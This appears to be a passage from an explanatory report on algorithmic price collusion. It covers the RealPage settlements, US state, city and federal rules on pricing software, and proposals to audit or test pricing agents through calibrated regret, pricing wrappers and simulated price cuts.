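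But another clause allows Greystar to use any product that complies with RealPage's judgment, even if the product doesn't meet the stricter software terms. Once the court approved that judgment, Greystar's federal settlement also allowed a model trained on rivals' year-old data. The state settlements may be stricter. WSOC-TV, a station in Charlotte, reports that Greystar paid $7 million to settle with several states and agreed not to set rents with RealPage.

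A judge approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement resolves only the federal government's claims, and WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina's own case was continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal deal makes the states' claims moot, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In July the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge. Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 landlords, and a court has approved settlements in that case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

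The Justice Department cautions that the right limits on nonpublic data depend on the industry. Its terms for RealPage rely on facts about US renting, such as the length of a typical lease. A 12-month delay on data would have quite a different effect on petrol pricing, because stations change their prices several times a day.

### State, city and federal rules

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The text quoted in Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) prohibits such an algorithm only "as part of a contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy". The law also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's price. Alston & Bird (2025) overstate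 the law when they summarize it as prohibiting shared algorithms that contain competitor data, even public data. Legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data.

AB 325 therefore hardly restricts the data a pricing algorithm may use. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith describe it in *AB 325 and SB 763* as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". Plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, but their complaint no longer needs to allege facts suggesting that the firms could not have acted independently. The law does not affect a firm that develops its own pricing software, according to a statement quoted in Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

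New York's law, A1417B, covers only rental housing but restricts data more directly. It applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows those recommendations breaks the law, and nobody has to prove a separate agreement. The law makes no exception for public or old data.

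In 2024 San Francisco passed the first city ban on selling or using software that draws on competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies. Philadelphia, Minneapolis and other cities followed with similar ordinances. In 2025 RealPage sued Berkeley and New York State, arguing that their restrictions on its recommendations violate its freedom of speech.

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would extend the city approach to the whole economy by prohibiting any pricing algorithm that uses, incorporates or was trained on nonpublic competitor data, with no exemption for old data. It would also require larger firms to disclose their use of pricing algorithms and let federal enforcers demand a report on how an algorithm works.

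| Rule | Markets | Data covered | Must someone prove an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 325 | all | any competitor data in shared software | yes, unless there was coercion |
| New York A1417B | rental housing | data collected from two or more landlords | no |
| San Francisco ordinance | rental housing | competitors' nonpublic data | no |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | all | competitors' nonpublic data | no |

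None of these rules would affect the agents of Calvano and colleagues, which used only their own profits and public prices.

### Barring the use of rivals' public prices

Some economists and lawyers would therefore restrict the use of public prices as well. Their reasoning comes largely from *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown, 2023), which tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. Some retailers could change a price within the hour, while others changed prices once a week, and the slower ones charged more for the same products.

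Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the firms never collude. A slow firm sets its price knowing that a fast rival's software will see it and respond. The fast firm charges whatever earns it the most given the slow firm's price. If the slow firm cuts its price, the fast firm cuts its own too, so the cut wins few customers. If the slow firm raises its price, the fast firm raises its own by less, which still reduces the number of customers the slow firm loses. The slow firm therefore does best by starting with a high price.

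In the standard simulated market, both firms would charge 1.473 if they set prices at the same time. If firm 2 can instead respond to firm 1's price, firm 1's most profitable price is about 1.64, and firm 2 responds with about 1.545. The average of these prices corresponds to a price index of about 0.26. Firm 1's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.237 and firm 2's to 0.295, so both firms gain, but the faster firm gains more. For the allergy medicines, Brown and MacKay estimated that algorithms raised average prices by about 5 percent.

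Prices rise in this model because firm 1 anticipates firm 2's reaction. Neither firm punishes the other, and firm 2 even follows the best-response rule from the previous section, so a ban on reward–punishment schemes would not change the outcome. If firm 2's software could not use firm 1's price, firm 1 would have no reaction to anticipate and would lose its reason to charge more. Brown and MacKay therefore suggest preventing algorithms from conditioning on rivals' prices. Limiting how often firms may change prices would work similarly.

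MacKay and the law professor Samuel Weinstein turned this into a legal proposal in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022). They argue that antitrust law cannot deal with price increases that involve no collusion, so regulators should set rules for the algorithms themselves, including which inputs they may use. Brendan Ballou, an antitrust lawyer, had proposed a different approach in *The "No Collusion" Rule* (2021), arguing that the Federal Trade Commission could restrict pricing based on competitors' prices by regulation, without waiting for Congress.

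A ban on pricing algorithms using rivals' prices would still let a manager check a rival's price and respond by hand. This exception makes sense in Brown and MacKay's model, where the harm comes from a response so quick and reliable that the slower firm can count on it. It would seem odd if the aim were to stop firms from watching each other. The ban would be much less effective, though, if an employee copied rivals' prices into the software every morning.

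### Taking away the agent's memory

A regulator could let the agent see current prices but forbid it to base decisions on earlier ones. An agent that cannot use past prices cannot punish a rival's earlier price cut, so if neither agent can use them, the two would in theory compete in each period as if it were the only one.

The best experimental evidence for such a limit is the modest profit gain that Calvano and colleagues found among agents without past prices. (A related proposal limits how far ahead an agent plans, which changes its objective rather than its inputs.)

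Those agents still had a kind of memory. Each kept a table with a running estimate of what each of its 15 possible prices earned, and those earnings depended on the rival's price at the time. The agents could not learn without these estimates.

### How algorithms that ignore their rivals reach high prices

Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (2021) that estimates like these can lead to prices above the competitive level. The sellers in their model use software that experiments with prices and estimates demand as if there were no competitors. The software does not observe rivals' current or past prices, so it would satisfy every input rule described so far.

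The software uses a method called upper confidence bound. For each price, it takes the average profit earned so far and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for prices it has rarely tried. It then charges the price with the highest total. In the long run it mostly charges the price that seems to earn the most, but still tries the others now and then.

Harrington's two-price market is enough to show the problem. Suppose that both firms install this software on the same day.

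1. Both agents try the low price first and earn 2 each.
2. Both then try the high price and earn 4 each.
3. Their records are identical, so both conclude that the high price is better and keep charging it.
4. As the low price goes untested, its bonus slowly grows. It becomes large enough for both agents in the same period, so they test the low price together, earn 2 again and return to the high price.

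A firm that undercut alone would earn 6, but neither agent ever undercuts alone. Each agent's experiments measure the effect of changing both prices, but the agent treats the results as the effect of changing only its own.

The high price can look better even if the two agents' prices do not always match. Suppose the rival's price matches the agent's own with probability *m*. The low price then earns 2*m* + 6(1 − *m*) on average, and the high price earns 4*m* + 1(1 − *m*). The high price looks better whenever *m* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the two firms experiment independently and use each price half the time, *m* is one half and both agents correctly learn that the low price earns more.

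Hansen, Misra and Pai found that the prices sellers reach depend on how much each price experiment reveals compared with the random variation in sales. When sales are noisy, the sellers' records soon diverge, so they test prices at different times and end up at competitive prices. When there is little noise, their experiments stay correlated and prices settle above the competitive level, possibly as high as the joint-monopoly price.

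A market with continuous prices shows that partial correlation has partial effects. Let firm 1 sell 12 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ units at no cost, with firm 2 in the mirror-image position. The competitive price is 4 and the joint-monopoly price is 6. Let *r* be the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise during experiments when the firm's own price rises by 1. Firm 1 really loses 2 sales for each unit it adds to its price, but the rival's simultaneous increase gives some of them back. Software that ignores the rival therefore estimates a loss of only 2 − *r*. If both firms make this mistake, their prices settle at

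price = 12 / (3 − *r*)

This equals 4 when their experiments are unrelated, 4.80 when *r* is one half, and 6 when the prices always move together.

In this market, a ban on using rivals' prices can make matters worse. If the software could use *p*₂, it could separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its rival's, estimate the correct loss of 2 sales, and return to the competitive price of 4. The extra data would fail to help only if the two prices always moved together, because no calculation could then separate their effects. A regulator worried about this mechanism would do better to make firms randomize their price experiments independently than to restrict their data.

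How often this happens outside simulations is uncertain. It requires rivals to experiment in similar ways at similar times, with sales steady enough for their records to stay alike. Sales at a small shop that sells a few items a day are far too noisy. The conditions are more plausible for a high-volume product whose sellers use the same vendor, particularly if the vendor schedules price tests for all of them.

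### What an agent can infer and what it loses

Even an agent that responds to its rivals' prices may not need the forbidden data. In Harrington's market, a firm that charges the high price can infer its rival's price from its own profit, because it earns 4 if the rival also charged the high price and 1 if the rival undercut it. An agent could therefore charge the high price until its profit falls to 1, and the low price from then on. This rule reproduces permanent punishment exactly, although the agent never observes a rival's price.

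The clue is less exact in the standard market but still strong. When both firms charge 1.78, each serves about 41 percent of customers. If one cuts its price to 1.54, the other's share falls to about 25 percent. In practice, a firm may also lose sales for other reasons, such as bad weather. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms can collude despite this kind of uncertainty. In their model, no firm sees how much the others produce, so they all start a price war whenever the market price falls below a certain level. Price wars therefore sometimes break out when no firm has cheated, which makes collusion less profitable but does not end it.

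To remove this information completely, a regulator would have to hide the agent's own sales from it, and without that data the agent cannot estimate demand. Other substitutes are easier to restrict. For example, a vendor could supply a "demand forecast" that actually summarizes competitors' prices. The RealPage settlement guards against something close to this by restricting the data used in training as well as in live pricing. However, its definition of public data includes rents quoted to anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter, so data can count as public without having been published.

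Hiding rivals' prices also prevents responses that benefit buyers. Suppose that in the standard market a rival finds a cheaper supplier and cuts its price from 1.473 to 1.30. An agent that can see the cut does best by lowering its own price to about 1.405. Without that data, it stays at 1.473 until its sales fall, and it may then mistake the cause. Rivals' prices can also provide early information about demand, as when hotels across a city raise their rates because a conference has been announced.

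The delay also has a benefit, because a firm that cuts its price keeps the extra customers for longer before rivals respond. By the formula above, at the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, permanent punishment deters undercutting only if rivals notice within 13 periods. For agents that reprice every few minutes, 13 periods is about an hour, and the discount factor would be so close to 1 that the delay would have to be far longer to make undercutting profitable. A ban on using rivals' public prices is therefore most likely to help where sales are too noisy to reveal a price cut quickly, and least likely where a few sellers of a high-volume product can infer each other's prices from their own sales.

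## Auditing the prices an algorithm has set

Restricting an agent's data does not help if the agent can infer what it may not see. An auditor can instead examine the prices the agent charged and the sales that followed, whatever data the agent used. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit of this kind. The auditor does not need the seller's source code, its rivals' prices or its exact costs. The audit applies the best-response rule after the event and measures how much profit the seller missed by not charging the most profitable price in the market it faced.

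### Calibrated regret

Calibrated regret is the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. In Harrington's two-price market, a firm that charges the high price alongside its rival earns 4 per period. If it had charged the low price each time and the rival's prices had stayed the same, it would have earned 6, so its calibrated regret is 2. A firm that always charges the low price has no regret, whatever its rival does.

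Like the best-response rule, this calculation holds the rival's prices fixed and leaves out how the rival would have reacted. A related measure, policy regret, includes those reactions, so a seller can have no policy regret while colluding. Hartline and colleagues therefore consider algorithms that minimize policy regret unsuitable for pricing.

In the standard simulated market, two agents that both charge 1.775 earn about 0.322 each. Either could have earned about 0.353 by charging 1.60 while the other kept its price, so each has a calibrated regret of 0.031, or roughly a tenth of its profit. The regret is the same whether punishment keeps the prices up or the agents never learned to undercut, so an auditor doesn't need to determine which explanation is correct.

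Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if it approximately best responds to its market. They reason that a colluding seller keeps its price above the level that would serve its own interest given what the others charge. A seller can comply with this standard on its own, whatever its rivals do. If all sellers comply, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-period market, a pattern of prices in which no seller, knowing the price it is about to charge, would gain by charging a different one.

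This definition still allows sellers' prices to move together. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, and charging more on those days is not collusion. The word "calibrated" refers to this allowance. A seller may charge different prices in different circumstances, but each price has to be the best one for the rounds in which the seller used it.

Firms can meet this standard, because computer scientists have known since the 2000s how to write algorithms whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero against any opponents. Even Q-learning algorithms reached competitive prices in an experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes when they also received data on what the prices they had not charged would have earned (reviewed in Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

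### From sales records to a pass or a fail

The audit starts with a log of each pricing round, which might be the arrival of one buyer. In each round, the seller's software assigns a probability to every price on a fixed list and draws one at random. The seller records the probabilities, the price drawn and the resulting sales. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers could use cryptography to prove they drew the price at random.

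The log records sales only at the prices the seller charged, so the auditor must estimate what would have happened at other prices. Suppose the software offers a price of 0.55 in one round out of ten, chosen at random. Over 1,000 rounds, about 100 buyers see that price, and 35 of them accept it. The auditor counts each of these sales as ten and all other rounds as zero, which gives an estimate of 350 sales, or 35 percent, if every round had offered 0.55. This method, called propensity scoring, is right on average because the software chooses the rounds at random, but it is imprecise for rare prices. A single sale at a price offered once in a thousand rounds counts as a thousand sales.

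The auditor then calculates calibrated regret at an assumed unit cost *c*:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

The sum runs over all T rounds. Here pₜ is the price in round t, xₜ(p) is what the seller would have sold in that round at price p, and σ is a replacement rule that assigns a new price to each old one. A rule may replace 0.60 with 0.50 and leave 0.30 alone, but it must treat every round with a price of 0.60 alike. The auditor can therefore find the best replacement for each price separately and add up the gains. (The audit averages over the logged probabilities for each round, which reduces the influence of luck in the draw.)

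The auditor knows only a plausible range for the seller's cost, so it computes R(c) across that range and keeps the lowest value. This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt, because the audit treats prices as plausibly non-collusive if they would be close to optimal at even one cost in the range. Hartline and colleagues compare this with courts' reluctance to judge what a manager was thinking.

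The regulator sets the pass mark by choosing a target level of regret, *r*. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most 2*r*. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is *r* or less will almost certainly pass, and a seller whose regret is 2*r* or more at every plausible cost will almost certainly fail. Neither result is guaranteed for sellers in between. The margin grows when the software rarely tries some prices, so a competitive seller that experiments too little can fail for lack of evidence.

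### Why the weaker regret test is not enough

In Hartline and colleagues' example, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and seller 2 a cost of 0.2. Each buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers collude at about 0.60 and 0.66, seller 1's average profit per buyer rises from about 0.159 to 0.171 and seller 2's from 0.114 to 0.120.

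Both sellers have calibrated regret at the collusive prices. When seller 2 charges 0.66, seller 1 would earn the most, 0.177, by charging 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006. When seller 1 charges 0.60, seller 2's best price is 0.56, and its regret is about 0.009. The audit must measure these small amounts precisely to catch either seller.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. Economists call the shortfall external regret, or best-in-hindsight regret. The two measures are identical while each seller sticks to one price. They differ once seller 1 can recognize the quarter of buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It offers these buyers a price of 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price.

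| Seller 1's prices | To low-value buyers | To all others | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it charges | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.178 |
| Best single price | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| Best replacement for each price | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.197 |

Seller 1 passes the simpler test because it earns slightly more than it would have at the best single price. Its profit from the low-value buyers, whom seller 2 never serves at 0.66, hides what it gives up by not competing for the other buyers. Seller 1's calibrated regret is 0.019, because it could have earned more by keeping the price of 0.30 and replacing only the 0.66. Even replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have gained it 0.013.

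Two limitations weaken the example. Seller 2 charges everyone the same price and would fail either test, with a regret of about 0.008, and the example depends on seller 1's private information about buyers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example that avoids these limitations. Neither seller has private information, and both pass the simpler test at supracompetitive prices.

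In that example, seller 2 uses a mean-based learner, a common type of algorithm that favours the price that would have earned the most over all rounds so far. Seller 1 can exploit this by behaving one way until some price has built up a large lead in seller 2's totals, and then changing its behaviour. Seller 2 keeps charging that price until the lead is gone. Seller 1 can arrange this so that both prices are above the competitive level for a fixed share of all rounds and both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium.

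An algorithm with low calibrated regret resists this because it keeps separate totals for the rounds in which it charged each price. Hartline explains that it starts a fresh record when it switches to a new price, so the old price's accumulated lead no longer distorts its choices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves that two mean-based learners reach the competitive price when they face each other in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. But a regulator cannot choose a seller's opponent, so the calibrated test is the safer requirement.

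### How much data the audit needs

The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices on the list, p_max is the highest of them, α is the acceptable probability of error and π is the smallest probability with which the software offers any price. Halving the target regret quadruples the number of rounds, and so, nearly, does halving π.

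The audit needs a very large number of rounds even in the small example above. Suppose the list has 19 prices, from 0.05 to 0.95. To catch a seller whose regret is 0.006, the regulator needs a target of about 0.003. If the software offers every price at least once in a thousand rounds and the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 700 trillion rounds, which would take 22 years with a million buyers per second. The software could shorten the audit by experimenting more, but random prices lose money, and those losses count as regret. In this market, a competitive seller that drew its price at random in 5 percent of rounds would reach the target of 0.003 from those losses alone.

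The formula gives the amount of data needed in the worst case, and much less may be enough in practice. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large, recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales, and leave finding a better bound as an open problem. A regulator could not just use less data, because the margin of error comes from the same worst-case mathematics, and with too few rounds every seller would fail, however competitive. The audit needs a tighter margin before anyone can apply it to a hotel or a petrol station.

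### Prices the seller never tries

The 2024 audit also required the software to give every price on the list some chance of being chosen in every round. Sellers may have good reasons to rule out some prices. A shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, or know that a certain price would be absurd for its product. Many sellers also have no record of these probabilities, only of the prices they charged.

The 2025 version allows for prices the seller never tried. Fewer people buy when the price rises, so sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the next lower price the seller did try. The auditor assumes that sales equal that maximum or, if the seller tried no lower price, that every buyer would have bought. This gives the highest regret consistent with the data, which the paper calls pessimistic regret.

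Suppose seller 1 charges the competitive price of 0.50 against a rival's 0.55 and earns 0.159. It need not try 0.25 or less, because its profit at 0.25 would be only 0.15 even if every buyer accepted. At 0.75, about 17 percent of buyers would buy. Even if just as many bought at 0.95, its profit would be only 0.143, so once it has tried 0.75 it can skip all higher prices. Together, these exclusions remove nine of the 19 prices. It must still try 0.55, because the auditor would otherwise assume that raising the price from 0.50 lost it no customers.

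If a seller has no record of the probabilities with which it chose each price, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price occurred over a period, provided the software changes its behaviour slowly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that their audit is at least as permissive as any other that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret. The remaining burden on honest sellers therefore comes from the missing data.

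The audit evaluates one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. Software could secretly flip a coin before its first sale to decide whether to collude. If the coin selects competition, the seller passes, even if the auditor has discovered the coin. The paper proves that no audit of sales data alone can avoid this limitation, because the data don't show what the software would have done had the coin landed the other way. A pass therefore applies only to the period audited, which is why the 2024 proposal would have firms pass the audit continually.

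### Sellers that pass at an inflated cost

Giving sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs creates a loophole, because when software settles on a single price, that price would usually be the best response at some cost. In the standard market, for example, when both firms charge 1.775, that price is collusive for a firm with a cost of 1 but competitive for a firm with a cost of about 1.35.

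Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested whether ordinary pricing software would end up using this loophole on its own. They ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each, using the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each seller used a Q-learning algorithm that had no memory of past prices, and gave it the correct costs. In most runs, prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55, and both sellers earned about 7 percent more than they would have at the competitive prices.

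Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the limit is 0.006, the seller fails the audit when the auditor knows its true cost and passes when the auditor considers a cost of 0.3 plausible. The true regret, calculated from actual demand, shows the same pattern and is lowest at an assumed cost near 0.25. No one lied in this experiment, and the sales data look the same as those of an honest seller with higher costs.

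The comparison leaves out the audit's margin of error. The software explored in only 1 percent of rounds, so after a million rounds the margin would be about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. These sellers would have failed the full test at every assumed cost, and so would any competitive seller that explored as little. The experiment still shows that the loophole is real, because more data would shrink the margin without revealing the cost.

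Hartline, Wang and Zhang propose to deal with this by combining two doctrines of American antitrust law. The *per se* rule is an outright prohibition, the kind Harrington proposed. Under the *rule of reason*, a court examines a practice's purpose, effects and market context before judging it. Requiring all pricing software to pass the audit would be a *per se* rule, and a seller that failed would have broken it. If the auditor knows little about costs, a case-by-case inquiry under the rule of reason would first establish which costs are reasonable in that market.

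They classify other proposals the same way. Applying a fixed set of tests to all software would be a *per se* rule, for instance, while examining source code in light of a particular market would fall under the rule of reason. They also list San Francisco's rent ordinance as an outright ban on algorithms, which overstates the ordinance's scope.

Many cases could depend on what the auditor can establish about costs. If seller 1 charges 0.60 against 0.65, its regret exceeds 0.003 only if its cost is assumed to be below about 0.15. The true cost is 0.1, so the auditor must rule out costs more than about 50% above it. That may be feasible for petrol, whose wholesale price is easy to look up. It is much harder for a hotel that may sell out, because selling a room today can mean turning away a guest who would pay more tomorrow, and that cost doesn't appear on any invoice.

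The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays constant. A petrol station that responds perfectly to a fluctuating wholesale price can appear to have regret, because no single cost explains all its prices. The auditor could analyse periods with similar costs separately, but would then have less data for each. Software vendors could help by recording the costs that their clients enter, as both papers suggest, although a client could still enter a false cost.

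*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) looks for signs of collusion in the structure of agents' learned strategies, without using demand or price benchmarks. This requires access to the strategies, which firms may want to keep confidential.

### Building the test into the agent

An audit detects regret after customers have paid. Chassang and Ortner (2023), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose a "pricing wrapper" that corrects it as it arises. The wrapper is a second program between the pricing agent and the market. In each period, the agent recommends a price and the wrapper sets the price the firm charges, based on past costs, prices, recommendations and profits.

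The wrapper tracks two kinds of regret. For each cost level and each pair of prices, it estimates how much more the firm would have earned by charging one price instead of the other. It also estimates how much more the firm would have earned by following the agent's recommendation. Known algorithms can drive all these regrets towards zero without prior knowledge of demand, by experimenting with prices and moving towards those that would have earned more.

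If the agent recommends 0.60 against a rival's 0.65, the wrapper will sometimes try 0.50, which earns more in the same period, and so will use it more often. The agent may account for the rival's retaliation, but the wrapper does not. If the agent instead recommends a higher price because it has detected a surge in demand, following the recommendation will be profitable and the wrapper will learn to do so. A competitive firm would therefore lose little in the long run by using the wrapper.

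No regulator has to understand or approve the agent for this to work, and the firm can keep replacing it with newer models. The wrapper also handles changing costs better than the audit does, because it records the cost in each period and compares periods with similar costs. But the firm supplies those costs, so it could defeat the wrapper by overstating them. A regulator would also need to check that the wrapper was running and that the firm was not overriding its prices.

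Chassang and Ortner point out that their guarantees hold only in the long run. They leave open how quickly a wrapper would work in a realistic market and whether it would harm competitive software in the meantime. Like an auditor, a wrapper has to estimate the profit from prices that were not charged, so it would have the same shortage of data at a firm with few sales.

A deeper problem with both proposals is that they treat competition as maximizing profit in the current period. A manufacturer may sensibly start with a low price because its production costs will fall as it gains experience. A firm with a long backlog may charge more because extra orders would raise its later costs. In the two-seller example, if seller 1 offered an introductory price of 0.35 against a rival's 0.55, it would fail the audit for charging too little. Its regret would be about 0.022, and about 0.010 even if the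 auditor assumed that its cost was zero.

An auditor could ignore regret about prices that were too low, but this would not help the firm with a backlog. Letting firms include future profits in the calculation would help both, but it could also allow collusion again. Chassang and Ortner give the example of a firm that intends to keep its prices high as long as its market share does not fall. Wanting to maintain a certain scale of production is reasonable, but this policy also threatens a price war against any rival that undercuts the firm. They raise the possibility of letting a firm plan ahead while treating the rest of the industry as something it cannot influence. They list extending wrappers to firms with legitimate long-term aims as an unsolved problem.

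### Whether low regret guarantees competitive prices

In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which sellers must have low regret for prices to be competitive. In their model, the products are identical, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, and prices come in small steps such as cents.

| Sellers with equal costs | Can prices stay high? |
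|---|---|
| Two, both with low calibrated regret | no |
| Two, both with only low best-in-hindsight regret | yes |
| Two, one of each kind | yes, for some kinds of demand |
| Three or more, at least two with low calibrated regret | no |

When both sellers have low calibrated regret, neither can earn more in the long run than about one price step on each unit sold. This is because a seller that regularly charges a high price while its rival charges the same or less would gain by replacing that price with a lower one. With three or more sellers, two compliant ones are enough, because they undercut each other and the rest must match them or lose their customers, so a regulator would not need to audit the whole market. However, this depends on the products being identical. If each seller has loyal customers, a third firm can keep its price high without losing all its sales.

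The "yes" entries mean that some, but not necessarily all, algorithms of that kind can sustain high prices. The danger also shrinks as the number of sellers grows. In the numerical examples of Maiti and colleagues, the profit available to sellers with only low best-in-hindsight regret was negligible with more than five firms.

Collusion without threats arises in the mixed case in the table. Hartline and colleagues (2025) reply that an audit would catch the seller with the fixed random pricing rule. The guarantee thus depends on enforcement against sellers that fail the audit.

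It is less clear that those sellers deserve punishment. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Hartline proposes banning all pricing algorithms except those with low calibrated regret. Aaron Roth, a co-author of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, objects that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. Hartline and colleagues answer that good algorithms are readily available, so a firm that wants to maximize profit has no business reason to use a bad one.

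The slower retailer in Brown and MacKay's model is a harder case because it is neither dumb nor colluding. In the standard market it earned 0.237 by charging 1.64. With the rival's price fixed at 1.545, it would have earned 0.254 by charging about 1.50, so its calibrated regret is 0.017 and it could fail the audit. The faster firm would pass, although it gains more from the high prices. Hartline accepts that a firm like the slower retailer is not competitive, doubts whether its conduct is collusion, and notes that nobody could tell it apart from a seller that charges too much out of ignorance. The audit is therefore easier to defend as a condition for using pricing software than as a definition of collusion.

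Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, describe a harm that an audit of one firm at a time may miss. They consider auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent but 1/2 if they always match, so the auctioneer receives a quarter less when they match. Each bidder's own bids look the same in both cases. The same arithmetic would apply to shoppers who take the lower of two posted prices. They would pay 1/3 on average if the prices vary independently between 0 and 1, and 1/2 if the prices always match.

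No test that uses only one bidder's history can detect that its bids are linked to a rival's, however much data the test has. Regret could in principle reveal the link, because a bidder that knew about it could do better. But honest bidders who bid with some randomness also have regret, and in simulations by Xu and colleagues the linked bidders had no more regret than the honest ones. An audit lenient enough to pass ordinary noisy bidders would therefore pass linked bidders too. Xu and colleagues have not proved this in general, and it depends on honest bidders making random errors of this kind.

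Two firms that use the same language model could submit correlated bids without planning to. Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each with three different sets of instructions. After accounting for what the bidders could see about each order, the remaining variation in bids had a correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model and almost zero between different models. That link is weak, and nobody has measured its effect on posted prices. Auditors could look for such links by comparing firms' records, but this produces false alarms. In 24 days of auction data from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, apparently honest bidders' bids were so strongly correlated that an auditor who accepted false alarms for 5 percent of pairs could flag only correlations above 0.5 to 0.8.

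## Inspecting and testing an algorithm before it sets prices

An audit of sales data catches a colluding agent only after customers have paid, and it needs more data than most sellers have. Before the agent sets real prices, an examiner could instead read its code, run it in a simulated market or, if it is a language model, read the reasoning it writes before choosing a price.

### Reading the code

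Harrington calls studying a program's code without running it *static testing*. This works for fixed rules. If a programmer has told the agent to charge a high price until a rival undercuts it and a low price from then on, an expert can find that instruction in the code. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper for the OECD, also expect that an examiner could detect such a scheme fairly easily if a person had built it in.

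An examiner can learn much less from the code of a learning agent. A Q-learner's updating formula is one line long and is the same whether the agent ends up competing or colluding. The examiner needs the table of values that the agent has learned, and can read the pricing rule from it by picking the price with the highest value in each situation. The table covers 225 situations for the agents of Calvano and colleagues, which remembered one period, and would have covered 50,625 if they had remembered two. With deep learning there is no such table, so Harrington doubts that static testing will be effective in practice.

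Reading the code can still answer narrower questions, such as which data the agent receives and what its owner has told it to maximize. The RealPage monitor, for example, can use the source code to check the settlement's limits on data. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (*Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, 2021) warn that small choices about learning settings, objectives and training data can greatly change how an algorithm behaves, which makes it easy to obscure the algorithm's purpose. They suggest giving regulators both the algorithm and its training data so they can experiment with it.

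### Watching how the agent responds

In *dynamic testing*, the examiner feeds the agent past prices, costs and demand conditions and records the prices it chooses. There are usually far too many combinations of inputs to try them all. With six sellers and 15 possible prices each, last period's prices alone can form more than 11 million combinations. Harrington proposes varying only the rivals' prices, for a representative sample of cost and demand conditions.

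Sampling those prices at random could still miss a punishment rule, because the rule may apply only when a seller departs from the collusive price. An examiner who tried 10,000 of the 11 million combinations would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of testing any particular one. A more efficient test is to let the agents settle on a price and then force one to undercut the other, as Calvano and colleagues did.

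In a policy article in *Science*, Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues (2020) proposed basing competition policy on this experiment. An examiner can discover an algorithm's rule by simulating departures from the current price while holding everything else fixed. If the rival then lowers its price, a cheaper supplier or a fall in demand cannot have caused the cut.

The *Science* article gives two reasons to treat such a price war as evidence of collusion rather than ordinary competition, even though it lowers prices. The price war remains a threat unless someone cuts a price, and it is temporary, because prices then return to their former high level. The article also lists two other signs of collusion, known from theory and from human collusion. Colluding firms may match each other's price changes, and they typically respond more strongly to a rival's price cut than to a price rise,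 whereas competing firms should show no such asymmetry.

A test that forces a price cut should also force a price rise as a check, because Q-learners may lower their prices after a rise too.

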